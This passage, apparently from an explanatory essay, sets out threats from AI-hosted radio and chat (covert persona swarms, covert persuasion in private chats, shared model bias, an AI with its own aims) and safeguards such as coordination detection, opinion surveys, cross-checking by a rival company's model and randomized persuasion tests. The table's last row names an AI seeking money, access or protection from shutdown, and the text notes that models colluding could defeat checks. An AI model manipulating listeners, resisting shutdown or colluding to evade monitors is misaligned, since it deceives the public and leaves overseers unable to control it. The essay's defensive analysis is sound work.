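| Threat | Useful safeguards | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| One popular host | Public record of its political instructions; two people to approve any change | A sudden rise in airtime for one cause, with little loss of audience |
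| Thousands of niche hosts | Public register of owners; limits on one owner's combined audience | Many channels take up the same subject in the same week |
| Covert personas | Detection of coordinated accounts; ways to prove that a user is human | People increasingly overestimate how many others hold an opinion |
| Private conversation | Disclosure of the AI's goal inside the chat; independent audits of conversations | More than about 8% of listeners accept invitations to chat |
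| Shared bias | Tests of each new model under many personas; use of several models | Hosts on one model have more similar slants than hosts on different models |
| An AI with its own aims | Limits on shared memory and money; checks by unrelated models | Unrequested appeals for money, access or protection from shutdown |

Covert personas are probably the hardest to stop fairly. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for unusual coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, so that no one has to decide what people may say. But real protests also produce bursts of similar posts, which a detector could mistake for a swarm. Requiring users to prove they are human would help, but many people lack identity documents, and dissidents may need to hide their names. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest checks that verify a person while letting them post anonymously. They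 also want platforms to stop paying for fake engagement, and they propose an international network of researchers to share evidence of attacks.

Surveys could give early warning of a swarm without anyone having to find its accounts. Researchers would ask people whether they support the toll and what share of their neighbours they think support it. If estimates of neighbours' support shifted while people's own support stayed the same, something would be distorting their picture of public opinion. The cause might be ordinary news coverage, so the shift would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that a swarm was responsible.

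The essay on misaligned AIs recommends preventing copies of an AI from sharing large stores of memory, and placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch one another's lies. A radio network could apply this by having another company's model check each day's programmes. The check would be less reliable if both models had learned the same bias or cooperated.

For large hosts, regulators could measure persuasion directly. An AI can produce two versions of a show, so an operator could give a small, random group of listeners a version that leaves out the political subject and survey both groups each month. The covert chatbot experiment could detect small shifts with fewer than 3,000 people, so the operator of a host with a million listeners could run this test continuously. A regulator could require the operator to publish the results before an election.
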